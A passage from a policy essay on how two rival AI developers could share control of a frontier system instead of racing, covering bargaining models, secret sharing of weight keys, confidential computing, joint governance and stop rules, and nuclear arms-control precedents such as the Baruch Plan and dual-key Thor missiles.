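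Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 to A and 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 to B. Sharing is worth 92 to them together, 12 more than the 80 they expect from racing.

| | A gets | B gets | Who prefers racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 56 | 24 | |
| Sharing, split equally | 46 | 46 | A |
| Sharing, two-thirds to A | 61 | 31 | Neither |

A needs at least 56 of the 92, or 61%. B will accept anything that leaves it 24, so A can get up to 74%. Any share for A between those figures leaves both better off. A would reject an equal split even if sharing were perfectly safe, because half of 100 is less than 56. With sharing at 8% risk, A would accept an equal split only if it thought the race had at least a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe.

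The companies could split the benefits unequally and still share control equally. A could take two-thirds of the profits, or two-thirds of the hours on the system, while each company has the same right to veto a successor. Equal vetoes are the point of the arrangement, and A may be more willing to grant them if it gets a larger share of the benefits in return for its lead.

### Holding B to the bargain

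Suppose that B receives the system, learns everything it can from it, and is then as likely as A to win any later race. If that race is as risky as the first, B can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 from leaving the agreement, so it can demand at least 40 of the 92. That leaves A with at most 57% of the total, or 52, which is less than the 56 it needs. Unless something holds B to the original terms, A won't sign, and the two companies will race even though neither wanted to.

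The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell analysed this commitment problem as a cause of war. A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now, even if both sides would gain from peace, because its rival can't credibly promise to keep its demands as modest once it is strong. Whether a bargain fails for this reason depends on how far power shifts compared with what the bargain creates. Here sharing creates 12 but raises the value of B's way out by 16, from 24 to 40.

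The problem is smaller if the shift is smaller. A can still get its 56 as long as B would have no more than a 45% chance of winning a later race. That is a reason to let B use the system without giving it a usable copy of the weights. But if B closed its own project when it joined, its chance of winning a later race might fall to 10%, and A could then push B down to 8, so B would refuse to sign unless something bound A too.

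B could also pay in advance. If it expects to get 40 by renegotiating later, an up-front payment between 4 and 16 would leave both companies better off than racing. Or B could agree to a penalty for leaving. If A takes exactly 61%, B gets 36, so the penalty must be at least 4. If sole control were worth a trillion dollars, that would be $40 billion, which might be hard to collect from a company that had just gained sole control of the strongest AI system in the world.

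The danger of a later race can also keep both developers in the agreement. In the Armstrong model, an even race is riskier than one with a clear leader. If the chance of catastrophe in the later race were 28% instead of 20%, leaving would be worth only 36 to B, and A could have its 56 without any penalty. I wouldn't want an agreement to depend on this, because B would have to believe the higher number when it was tempted to leave.

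### Rivals outside the agreement

A third developer, C, gives A and B more reason to share only if they are faster together than apart. Suppose C has a 20% chance of winning a three-way race, with A at 56% and B at 24%. With the same 20% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 64 to A and B together. If they share while C keeps racing, the risk falls less than before, say to 15%. If they are still 80% likely to beat C, sharing is worth 68, a gain of only 4. If vetoes and negotiations slow them down enough to push their chance below about 75%, they gain nothing by sharing. If pooling their researchers and chips raises it to 90%, the gain is 12.5, slightly more than if C didn't exist.

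The race model also suggests that an agreement between two companies out of many would do little for safety. If two of five fully hostile teams merge and everyone knows every team's capability, the risk under the table's assumptions falls from 83% to 80%, whereas merging ends the race when there are only two teams.

It would be hard to bring every developer in. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compares such an arrangement to the cartel of oil-exporting countries and writes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta "certainly wants no part of one". The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, already have a common interest in restraining companies like his. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two have lobbied together so that federal rules on frontier models also bind Meta and SpaceXAI. If the rules slowed C as much as they slowed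 A and B, the joint project would no longer be at a disadvantage.

American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China, where models with published weights are closing the gap. Amodei answers that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage (quoted in ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Whether he is right depends on the size of the lead and the length of the slowdown. If American developers were six months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would be gone in a year.

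*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the presence of China settles the matter in favour of racing. It argues that the case for a national race has severe problems even if one accepts key parts of its supporters' worldview. Besides, the Chinese threat counts against sharing only to the extent that sharing slows A and B down or makes the weights easier to steal.

### Who is ahead, and what the leaders want

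In the example, A and B agreed on A's chances. Suppose instead that A thinks it would win 70% of the time, while B thinks its own chance is 50%. A demands 56 and B demands 40, for a total of 96, but there are only 92 to divide. No split can satisfy both if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 115%.

Developers could plausibly be this optimistic. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree even about past revenue. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting overstates its revenue by billions of dollars, because it includes money that Anthropic later passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic says it follows established practice. The lead has also changed since ChatGPT put OpenAI ahead in 2022. An update to Anthropic's coding tool put Anthropic ahead in late 2025.

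A lead that may not last is worth less, which should make A more willing to share it. Agreeing would be easier still before anyone knew who would lead. If each company had an even chance of leading, racing would be worth 40 to each and an equal split would give each 46, so both would gain by signing. But if A then pulled ahead, it would have reason to regret signing, and the commitment problem would return, this time with A as the company that wants to leave.

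So far A has cared only about its own prize. If its leaders also counted a catastrophe as a loss of 83 or more, beyond the end of their profits, they would accept an equal split. They would also accept one if they thought nobody should have sole control, and so valued having it themselves at 82 or less rather than 100. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took any of society's losses into account.

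Both companies' leaders say they care about safety, and Altman says he wants power to be dispersed, but the companies' conduct has been mixed. Anthropic had promised to hold back any new model it didn't yet know how to make safe, whatever its rivals did. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it dropped that promise. Yet its later six-week delay didn't depend on any rival. In September, OpenAI said it would put off going public this year while it continued its safety efforts (ABC News), but a month later Altman told staff that the company couldn't give ground to competitors for now. I read this as evidence that both companies will give up something for safety, but probably not an entire lead.

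### Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic, the most obvious candidates for A and B, are run by people who dislike each other. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left in late 2020 to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. A *Wall Street Journal* account reprinted in To Vima traces the quarrel to arguments about control, credit and broken trust.

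One of those arguments was about who should have AGI. In 2017 an adviser hired by Amodei proposed that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually bring in the US government. Greg Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason and considered quitting.

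Another concerned the terms on which Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI in 2018. Altman promised him that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job, which Amodei felt was incompatible with the promise. Amodei would probably remember this if he were asked to share Anthropic's best system on the strength of Altman's word.

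Relations got worse in 2026. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had failed to reach, Amodei wrote to his staff that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and that many of Altman's comments were "straight up lies", according to Goldman. Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between the companies has itself led to a race towards more powerful models.

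Hostility like this raises the smallest share that A would accept. The example gave A nothing from B's success, which is full enmity in the Armstrong model. If A's leaders instead valued each unit that went to B at half a unit, the smallest share they would accept would fall from 61% to 48%, and an equal split would be possible. Distrust can lead to disaster even when both firms would have stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops, and if both think this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

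Still, companies whose heads can't stand each other often sign contracts, and the joint lobbying in Washington shows that these two can cooperate when it suits them. They even used some of the same banks while preparing to go public, and executives on each side pressed the bankers for news of the other's plans. Daily Sabah reports that some of the banks responded by putting up internal barriers between the teams working for each company, and kept both as clients.

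## How could control over one system be divided?

A can risk sharing its system if B can use it without getting a copy of the weights that B could take away. B will want the same assurance about A. The obvious first step is to encrypt the weights so that neither company can decrypt them alone.

### Splitting a key

A model's weights fill an enormous file, but the file can be encrypted with a key of about 80 digits, so A and B only have to divide the key. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) introduced a threshold scheme that turns a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them reveal it, while *k* − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. He recommended it for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate, as A and B do. With ordinary locks, a cabinet that opens only when six of eleven scientists are present needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to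 carry 252 keys. With Shamir's scheme, each scientist would keep one number, no longer than the secret.

The scheme works because it takes two points to determine a line. Suppose the key is 7 and the slope, chosen at random, is 3. The line is then 7 + 3*x*, using arithmetic modulo 11, in which counting goes back to 0 after 10. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3 the line has the values 10, 2 and 5 (since 13 − 11 = 2 and 16 − 11 = 5). A gets the 10, B gets the 2, and a third holder gets the 5.

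Any two holders can recover the key. A and B see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so going back one step from A's 10 gives the key, 7. Either of them can also recover it with the third holder, because every pair of points gives the same line. A alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. Exactly one slope fits each possible key from 0 to 10, and all the slopes were equally likely, so A has learned nothing about the key, and no amount of computing power would help. If three holders have to agree, a parabola replaces the line.

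Whoever draws the line knows the key, which would be a problem if A drew it. The companies can avoid this by each drawing a line and adding the two. Say A picks 4 + *x* and B picks 3 + 2*x*. Each company tells each of the other holders only the value of its line at that holder's point, and each holder adds the two values it has. A ends up with 5 + 5 = 10, B with 6 + 7 = 2 and the third holder with 7 + 9 = 5. These are the same shares as before, but no one has seen the key, 7.

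A bigger problem is that A trained the system and already has the weights in readable form. Encrypting one copy leaves the others readable, and B would have to trust A's claim that it had deleted them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training, and suggests that releasing them could require several parties to decrypt them jointly. If A and B lock the next model this way from the start, A never has a readable copy of it. Any copy A kept of the current system would lose value quickly at the present pace of progress, though A could still use it in the meantime to work on a secret successor.

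### How many holders must agree?

Suppose attackers get each holder's share with probability 0.1, each share is unavailable when needed with probability 0.05, and these events are independent. If both A and B must agree, attackers need both shares, so the chance of theft is 0.1² = 0.01. The chance of a lockout is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If two of three holders must agree, the chance of theft is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, and the chance of a lockout is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. In the last column below, A itself cheats and can get each of the other shares with probability 0.1.

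| Shares needed | Outsiders steal the key | Lockout | A cheats and gets the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 19% | 0.25% | 100% |
| Two of two | 1% | 9.75% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.725% | 19% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 0.12% | 5.2% |

Adding a third holder to a two-of-two rule makes a lockout about thirteen times less likely and theft nearly three times more likely. It also means that a cheating A could try to recruit the third holder instead of B. Three of five does better than two of two in every column of the table, but B loses its veto, because A and two of the outsiders can act without it. In general, any *k* of the *n* holders can act and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block. Of the rules in the table, only two of two, which is also used for dual-key missiles, lets either company block the other by itself.

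The real chances of theft are unlikely to be independent. A and B buy similar chips and run similar software, so one flaw could expose them both. A 2% chance of such a flaw would raise the risk of theft under two of two from 1% to about 3%.

Lockouts happen even to experts. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design schemes like Shamir's, had to void its 2025 election because one of three trustees lost his key, according to Schneier in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had required all three keys to read the result so that no two trustees could collude, according to its statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*. It will now require only two of the three, NDTV reports. On the table's assumptions, a three-of-three rule fails 14% of the time. The association could hold its election again, but if A and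 B lost the only key to a locked model, they would have to repeat the training.

### When the model runs

A split key protects a file in storage, but chips need the weights in readable form to answer a request, so the holders have to combine their shares first. Shamir's own example was a company that signs cheques with a machine, which reads three executives' cards, makes a temporary copy of the signing key, and destroys the copy afterwards. Signing a cheque takes only a moment, but a research system runs for months. During that time, anyone who controls the computers could copy the weights out of memory and then use them without the shares.

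Confidential computing is the main practical way to divide control over one system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the processor keeps a job's memory encrypted with keys that the computer's operator never has. On recent Nvidia systems, the protection also covers the links between chips. In a step called attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, so that someone far away can check what is running before sending it anything secret.

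A and B could write one server program together, and each company would release its key share only to machines that attest to running that exact program. The program would never export the weights. It would give each company its agreed hours and require signatures from both before modifying the model or starting to train a successor. A's engineers could then keep the machines running without being able to read their contents. Most of what the companies have to negotiate would be written into the program, and changing the program would also require both signatures.

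This slows the chips little enough to be practical. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the firm Confidential.ai, found that it lowered the speed of running models on Nvidia's B200 chips by about 1–3%, although the loss was 30–40% when the software was poorly configured. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss of 4–8% on the older H100. Training on eight chips lost 10–13% of its speed, so a 100-day run would take 11 to 15 days longer. The loss may differ for a leading model, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine and such a model trains on thousands of chips spread over many machines.

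They also assumed that the protection works, but it fails against someone who can open the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, broke it with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, when an earlier estimate for this kind of attack was about $170,000. They extracted the secret that Intel hardware uses to prove it is genuine. They could then pass Nvidia's checks while running the work with no protection. Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside what these products are meant to stop, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix existing processors with an update. If the machines are in A's building, B has to trust A not to carry out this attack, which a hobbyist could do.

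### Computing on weights that nobody holds

Secure multi-party computation splits each weight between the companies, so no chip holds it in readable form. Suppose a weight is 3. Modulo 11, 3 equals 8 + 6, so company A keeps the 8 and company B keeps the 6. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, A computes 8 × 2 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11, and B computes 6 × 2 = 12, which is 1. They add their results and get 6, which is 3 × 2, although neither knew the weight. A model run this way needs both companies for every answer. Either could stop it at once by switching off its own computers, and neither company's computers would hold a usable copy of the weights for the other to steal.

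Running a model this way is slow. If the input is secret too, the companies have to exchange messages for each multiplication. Between multiplications, the model also has to compare and round numbers, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) identifies these steps as the remaining bottleneck. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight systems for running models under encryption or secure computation and found that only two had handled a model with 7 billion weights or more. One of the two took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). *SIGMA*'s system took 44 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer, about a page and a half of text, takes over twelve hours.

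Ma and colleagues' method is 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as *SIGMA* on smaller models. It would take ten successive 1.5-fold speedups to bring the 44 seconds below one second, and the leading models are probably far larger than 13 billion weights. A system better than the best human researchers might well find a faster method, but A and B have to divide control of the system before they can use it to look for one.

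These fast methods also assume that the two sides don't collude and that both follow the protocol. Rivals probably won't collude, and if A and B do collude to extract the weights, they have in effect both consented. It is harder to assume that both will follow the protocol, because each company fears that the other will cheat.

Fully homomorphic encryption, a related technique, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. At the speed reported in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion weights would take about six minutes to process a 128-token input on one H100. The system hides the input from whoever runs the server, which would stop A from reading B's research questions but not from copying the weights.

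A compromise between the two approaches looks more promising. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system, which protects only a user's prompts, with MOSAIC, which also hides the model. In MOSAIC, one trusted chip disguises the big multiplications and sends them to untrusted chips, which return the results without learning the weights. For a model with 72 billion weights, the work on the trusted side took 43 milliseconds per token. Somebody still has to guard the trusted chip, though, and MOSAIC doesn't check the results, so A could sabotage B's answers if A ran the untrusted chips.

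### A neutral host

If physical access defeats the protection, neither A nor B should house the machines. A neutral host could keep both companies' engineers away from the hardware, and confidential computing could keep the host's staff from reading the weights through software. To steal the weights, A would have to break into the building or bribe someone who works there. Chuang and colleagues describe tightening this further by sending secrets only to individually approved processors known to be in secure places.

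The host shouldn't also hold a share of the key, because under a two-of-three rule it would then need only one of the developers to unlock the weights on machines elsewhere.

It isn't obvious who would host the system. The big cloud companies have the buildings and staff, but Google competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both Google and Amazon are Anthropic's commercial partners. A government would have the guards, but also the power to shut the system down or keep it for itself. The host also needs room for a very large number of chips. If only A's data centres are big enough, the machines could stay there under inspection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests random chip inspections and tamper-resistant cameras installed by a trusted party.

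The same work proposes building joint control into the chips. The chips would load new rules only if all the parties to an agreement, or a large fraction of them, had signed. Until then, the old rules would apply, so no party could leave the agreement by rewriting the rules on its own chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates multiparty control of training runs as "speculative" and says that no prototype exists. New chips also take years to design and build. If automated researchers arrive in 2027 or 2028, as frontier companies expect, A and B will have to rely on existing chips in a guarded building and a program that checks for two signatures.

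### A company owned by both

A and B need some way to decide what to sign, because a program can check that two people have signed but not whether training a successor is a good idea. They would usually do this through a joint company that owns the weights, rents the machines and contracts with the host.

Such a company could divide votes differently from profits. In the invented bargain where A needed 61% of the benefits, each developer could take 39 voting shares, and A could take another 22 non-voting shares. A would then receive 61% of the profits but hold half the votes. *Preamble for LessWrong* similarly separates votes from profits in a proposed "AGI Corp", with classes of shares that carry one, ten or a thousand votes each.

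If two companies split the votes evenly, neither can outvote the other, so they may want a third voter. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a useful model, although it is about countries. It borrows from Intelsat, a satellite organisation with weighted votes, and would give the United States 52% of the votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, but major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

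Suppose companies A and B each have 40% of the votes and an outside body has 20%. Any two of the three make a simple majority, so the outside body can settle everyday disputes about computing hours or maintenance. A two-thirds majority needs both A and B, since either company and the outside body together have only 60%. If training a successor requires two-thirds, neither company can impose it on the other, even with the outside body's support.

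Independent directors could also provide a third view. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts binding power to approve or refuse the training of new models and the expansion of a system's permissions. A and B could appoint such experts by contract, but the experts' independence would depend on who can dismiss them. If A can do it alone, they will be reluctant to oppose A. Requiring both companies to agree to a dismissal would protect them better.

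A board with formal authority can also fail to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board fired Altman, but a staff revolt led to his reinstatement. A joint board would have more control if its directors held the signing keys needed to start a training run. A revolt could still force them to resign or give in, but no run could start while they refused to sign.

### Two to start, one to stop

The five powers don't all need the same rule. A and B could require both signatures to train a successor, add a customer or loosen a restriction, but let either company stop the system alone. Similarly, Forethought would require two-thirds of the founding members to decrypt the weights, but give the leadership of every founding member access to the kill switches in the data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also allows different kinds of change to require approval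 from different parties.

The case for this asymmetry is that failing to stop a dangerous system can do much more harm than stopping a safe one. Suppose each company independently recognises a dangerous system 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. If either company can order a stop, they will stop 96% of dangerous systems and 19% of safe ones, compared with 64% and 1% if both have to agree. More false alarms are worth accepting when the harm would be harder to reverse.

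A stop rule is only useful if it actually stops the machines. One solution is to make the system's permission to run expire, say every week, unless both companies renew it. Either company could then stop the system by not renewing, without needing to reach a switch in the other's building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a comparable licensing scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. Each company would need several authorised signatories. If each had only one, and each signatory had a 5% chance of being unavailable, nearly one renewal in ten would fail by accident.

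B could still threaten a stop in a dispute about money. Applying every stop to both companies would help, because B would lose the system too, but that is a weak deterrent if B has kept its own research project running and A has closed its own. A time limit would be more effective. A stop might lapse after two weeks unless an independent director confirmed a safety reason for it. The director would have to understand the system well enough to judge that in time.

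Changing the rules raises a similar problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a party that finds a way around the restrictions on its chips and then refuses to sign the fix, leaving it the only party free of the rules. A and B could let either company tighten a restriction alone but require both to agree before loosening one. However, a change to a large program may tighten some restrictions and loosen others, and the companies may disagree about which it does. Somebody would have to review urgent fixes quickly, and that person could become one of the most powerful people in the arrangement.

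### Adding holders

A and B may want to start alone and add others later, such as a government, a safety institute or a third developer. Shamir's scheme makes part of this easy. On the line 7 + 3*x*, a fourth holder gets the value at *x* = 4, which is 19 − 11 = 8, and nobody else's share changes. The holders can also replace all their shares without changing the key, by choosing a new line that starts from the same 7. Shares stolen from the old line then can't be combined with new ones to recover the key.

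Raising the number of holders who must agree is harder. If A and B move from a line to a parabola, any three of the new shares are needed, but A and B can still recover the old key from their two old shares. Shamir notes that a share disappears only when its holder makes it inaccessible "even to himself". Newcomers should therefore insist that the file be encrypted again with a new key and the old file destroyed. Even then, they would have to trust that A and B hadn't kept a copy.

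The founders might also resist a three-of-five threshold because it removes the veto that A and B each got in exchange for giving up sole control. Nesting one threshold inside another preserves both vetoes. The key needs all three of its pieces, held by A, B and a panel of outsiders, and the panel's piece is split so that any two of its three members can supply it. A and B can then no longer act together without outside consent. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of theft falls from 1% to 0.03%, while the chance of a lockout rises only from 9.75% to 10.4%.

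Once the system is making both companies rich, they will have little reason to bring anyone else in. They could therefore write a schedule for admitting others into the original agreement, for example by requiring that the panel join before they train the first successor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which updates can change the rules for accepting later updates, so the program could block training of a successor until the panel's keys were in place. Voting shares can follow a similar timetable. Forethought proposes selling equity in stages, which would also pay for successive training runs, but giving votes only to countries.

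### Deadlock

Shamir warned that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". For example, A might want to train a successor, and B might refuse to sign, saying that the safety tests are inadequate, while A suspects that B really wants more computing hours. The shared system would keep running under the old rules, so both companies would still have their customers and profits, but neither could improve it. Meanwhile, a third developer outside the agreement could keep improving its own system. At the current pace, that system's time horizon would more than triple in six months, and each month of delay would give A more reason to cheat.

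When the companies disagree, which one gives way depends largely on what happens to the system by default. If it keeps running until they agree, the company that is satisfied with it can wait. If it stops, the company that needs it less has the advantage, and that is probably the one that kept more of its own research going. Since either default favors one company, they should choose it before they know which of them will be in the stronger position.

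Joint ventures have standard ways to resolve a deadlock, but most of them would be dangerous here. In a common type of buy-out clause, one partner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. This gets a fair price for a factory, but here it would leave either A or B in sole control of the system. Dissolving the venture and giving each company a copy of the weights would restart the race with neither ahead, which is when the race model predicts the fewest precautions.

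That leaves ways of reaching a decision without ending the arrangement. An independent director could have a casting vote, but if it covered successors, neither company would have a real veto over the most important decision. A deadline could help with smaller matters, where silence for a week might count as consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what to do when a signatory doesn't respond as an open question. For successors, silence should probably count as refusal, and A and B may have to accept that some disagreements will leave them stuck. If B is right about the safety tests, being stuck for a few months is much better than the alternative.

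## What do arms-control agreements show?

Governments have tried to limit or share control over nuclear weapons since 1946, and they have run into most of the problems that A and B would face. In the earliest attempt, which is also the closest to A's position, the United States offered to hand a monopoly on the atomic bomb to an international body, but the plan failed.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed American research during the war, thought this lead would be gone in three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*. That March, five consultants to the State Department, including Barnard and Oppenheimer, proposed giving it up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) described their plan for an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, the plants that turned it into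 bomb material, and the bombs.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixed only the first step of the handover, which was to give the Authority control of raw materials. Governments could negotiate when to transfer everything else, including the stockpile of bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants thought the timing might decide whether countries accepted the plan, but wouldn't affect whether it worked. They also reassured American readers that the plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so if the plan broke down, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". A Soviet reader could infer that the Soviet Union would then be at a disadvantage.

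They planned to release secrets in stages too. Other countries would first get enough theory to understand the proposal and to see that the Americans weren't hiding anything important. Practical know-how would follow when the Authority needed it, and weapons research could come years later. The consultants guessed that the theory might save a rival about a year, or no time at all, because the rival would still have to build the plants. A can't release its weights in stages, since B could run them at once on chips it already owns. But A could give B more hours on the system as the agreement progressed.

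The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the control system was working and countries had agreed on punishments for violators. Baruch also demanded that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate.

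Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls. The veto would stay. Since only the United States had any stocks, it would have had to disarm without knowing whether inspections would follow.

On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union. Talks continued until 1948 without a result, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The consultants had expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but it changed in less than three and a half.

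Rewording Baruch's demand about the veto might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Americans also did little to encourage trust. They tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and in August Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain.

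The order of steps would have been hard to accept even for a Soviet leader who wanted a deal. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, with only an American promise to give them up later. A would create the same commitment problem if it asked B to close its own project before A gave up sole control of the weights. A and B can partly avoid this because key shares for a new model can go to both companies at the same moment, whereas nobody could have handed over Oak Ridge that quickly. But A's readable copy of the current system is more like the American stockpile, since B would have to trust A to destroy it.

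Baruch was right that a violator shouldn't be able to veto its own punishment, but this rule is hard to apply with only two members. If A can't vote on whether A has cheated, B decides alone. A and B would therefore need an outside judge for accusations of cheating, even if they wanted no outside help with anything else.

### Two keys for one missile

Britain once had a right of consent over the American bomb. At Quebec in 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that neither country would use atomic weapons against anyone without the other's consent. Britain consented to their use against Japan in July 1945. But the Americans had all the bombs, so nothing except the agreement obliged them to seek Britain's consent. Britain gave up the right in January 1948 as part of a new deal on uranium and information.

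Britain had a veto over the launch of Thor missiles, enforced by a physical lock. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States supplied 60 of the missiles, each with a warhead of more than a megaton, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) stationed them at 20 sites in eastern England. The RAF operated the missiles, while the United States kept custody of the warheads, as American law required. A launch required both governments to agree and two officers to use their keys. The British officer's key started the countdown, and the American officer's key armed the warhead.

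This prevented either government from launching a working Thor by itself, provided that each kept hold of its key, but either could still start a nuclear war with other weapons. The United States had hundreds of bombers that the British couldn't veto, and Britain had its own bombers and bombs. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the RAF had 59 of the 60 Thors ready for use, while the Americans put their own bombers on high alert without asking the British. A veto over the shared AI system would be similarly limited, because B couldn't use its key to stop A from running a second research system in another building.

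The locks depended on guards and goodwill, because the two officers worked at the same site among RAF personnel. American custody was even weaker at some other NATO bases. In 1960 a congressional delegation found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs already loaded, and little more than a single American sentry to stop them from taking off. The United States developed coded locks, called permissive action links, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for nuclear weapons held for NATO in Europe. An ally that seized a bomb could no longer use it without the code. Encrypting an AI system's weights would protect them in much the same way, except that the United States alone held the weapon codes, so the locks restricted only its allies.

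The arrangement ended because the Americans no longer needed it. By 1962 they could hit the Soviet Union with missiles launched from the United States, and they told Britain that they would stop supporting Thor after October 1964. Britain retired the missiles in 1963. Its veto had mattered only while the United States wanted missiles in England, just as B's would matter only while A needed the shared system. If A builds something better elsewhere, it can stop maintaining the old system without breaking any rule.

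While Thor was in service, the United States proposed a much larger shared force for NATO, the Multilateral Force. The 1963 version would have had 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with sailors from at least three countries on every ship. The US Navy successfully tested a multinational crew on the destroyer USS *Claude V. Ricketts* from 1964 to 1965.

The allies never agreed on who could fire the missiles. If the United States kept a veto, West Germany and the others would be paying for weapons they couldn't use without the approval of Washington, which had already promised to defend them with its own weapons. If Washington gave up its veto, the allies could in theory start a nuclear war without it. The Soviet Union also strongly objected to any German share in nuclear weapons. France did not want to join the force, and Britain proposed a different one. President Johnson stopped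 pressing for the original force in December 1964, and it was never built.

Requiring everyone's consent is a serious defect in a weapon meant to deter an attack. If eight governments each had a 90% chance of agreeing to a justified launch, and decided independently, all eight would agree only 43% of the time. Requiring consent is less of a problem for training a successor, where a mistaken refusal usually only causes a delay. The shared system would also be better than anything else B could use, an advantage the Germans wouldn't have had.

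### Two rivals as each other's inspectors

Under military rule, Argentina and Brazil both ran secret programmes to enrich uranium. Enrichment produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs. Argentina announced its success in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Neither had built a bomb, but each had reason to suspect the other wanted one.

Argentina and Brazil became less suspicious of each other before they wrote any rules. In 1987, when both countries had civilian governments, Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, took Brazil's president, José Sarney, to see Argentina's enrichment plant. Sarney showed him Brazil's the following year. In 1991 the two countries promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

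ABACC's staffing would suit A and B well. Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of its governing commission. They alternate each year in filling the top post in the secretariat, and the other country supplies the deputy. About a hundred inspectors are available, most of whom have regular jobs in their countries' nuclear organisations. Each inspects the other country's plants, and therefore has both the expertise to notice cheating and a national interest in reporting it. They carry out roughly a hundred inspections a year, many of them jointly with the IAEA, the model for the proposed AI inspectorate.

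A nuclear plant declares how much uranium came in, how much went out and how much is left, and inspectors check these figures by weighing containers, taking samples, and examining seals and cameras. If 1,000 kilograms came in and 700 went out, about 300 should remain, and the plant has to explain a large shortfall. This method can't detect whether someone has copied A's model weights, because copying leaves the original file in place.

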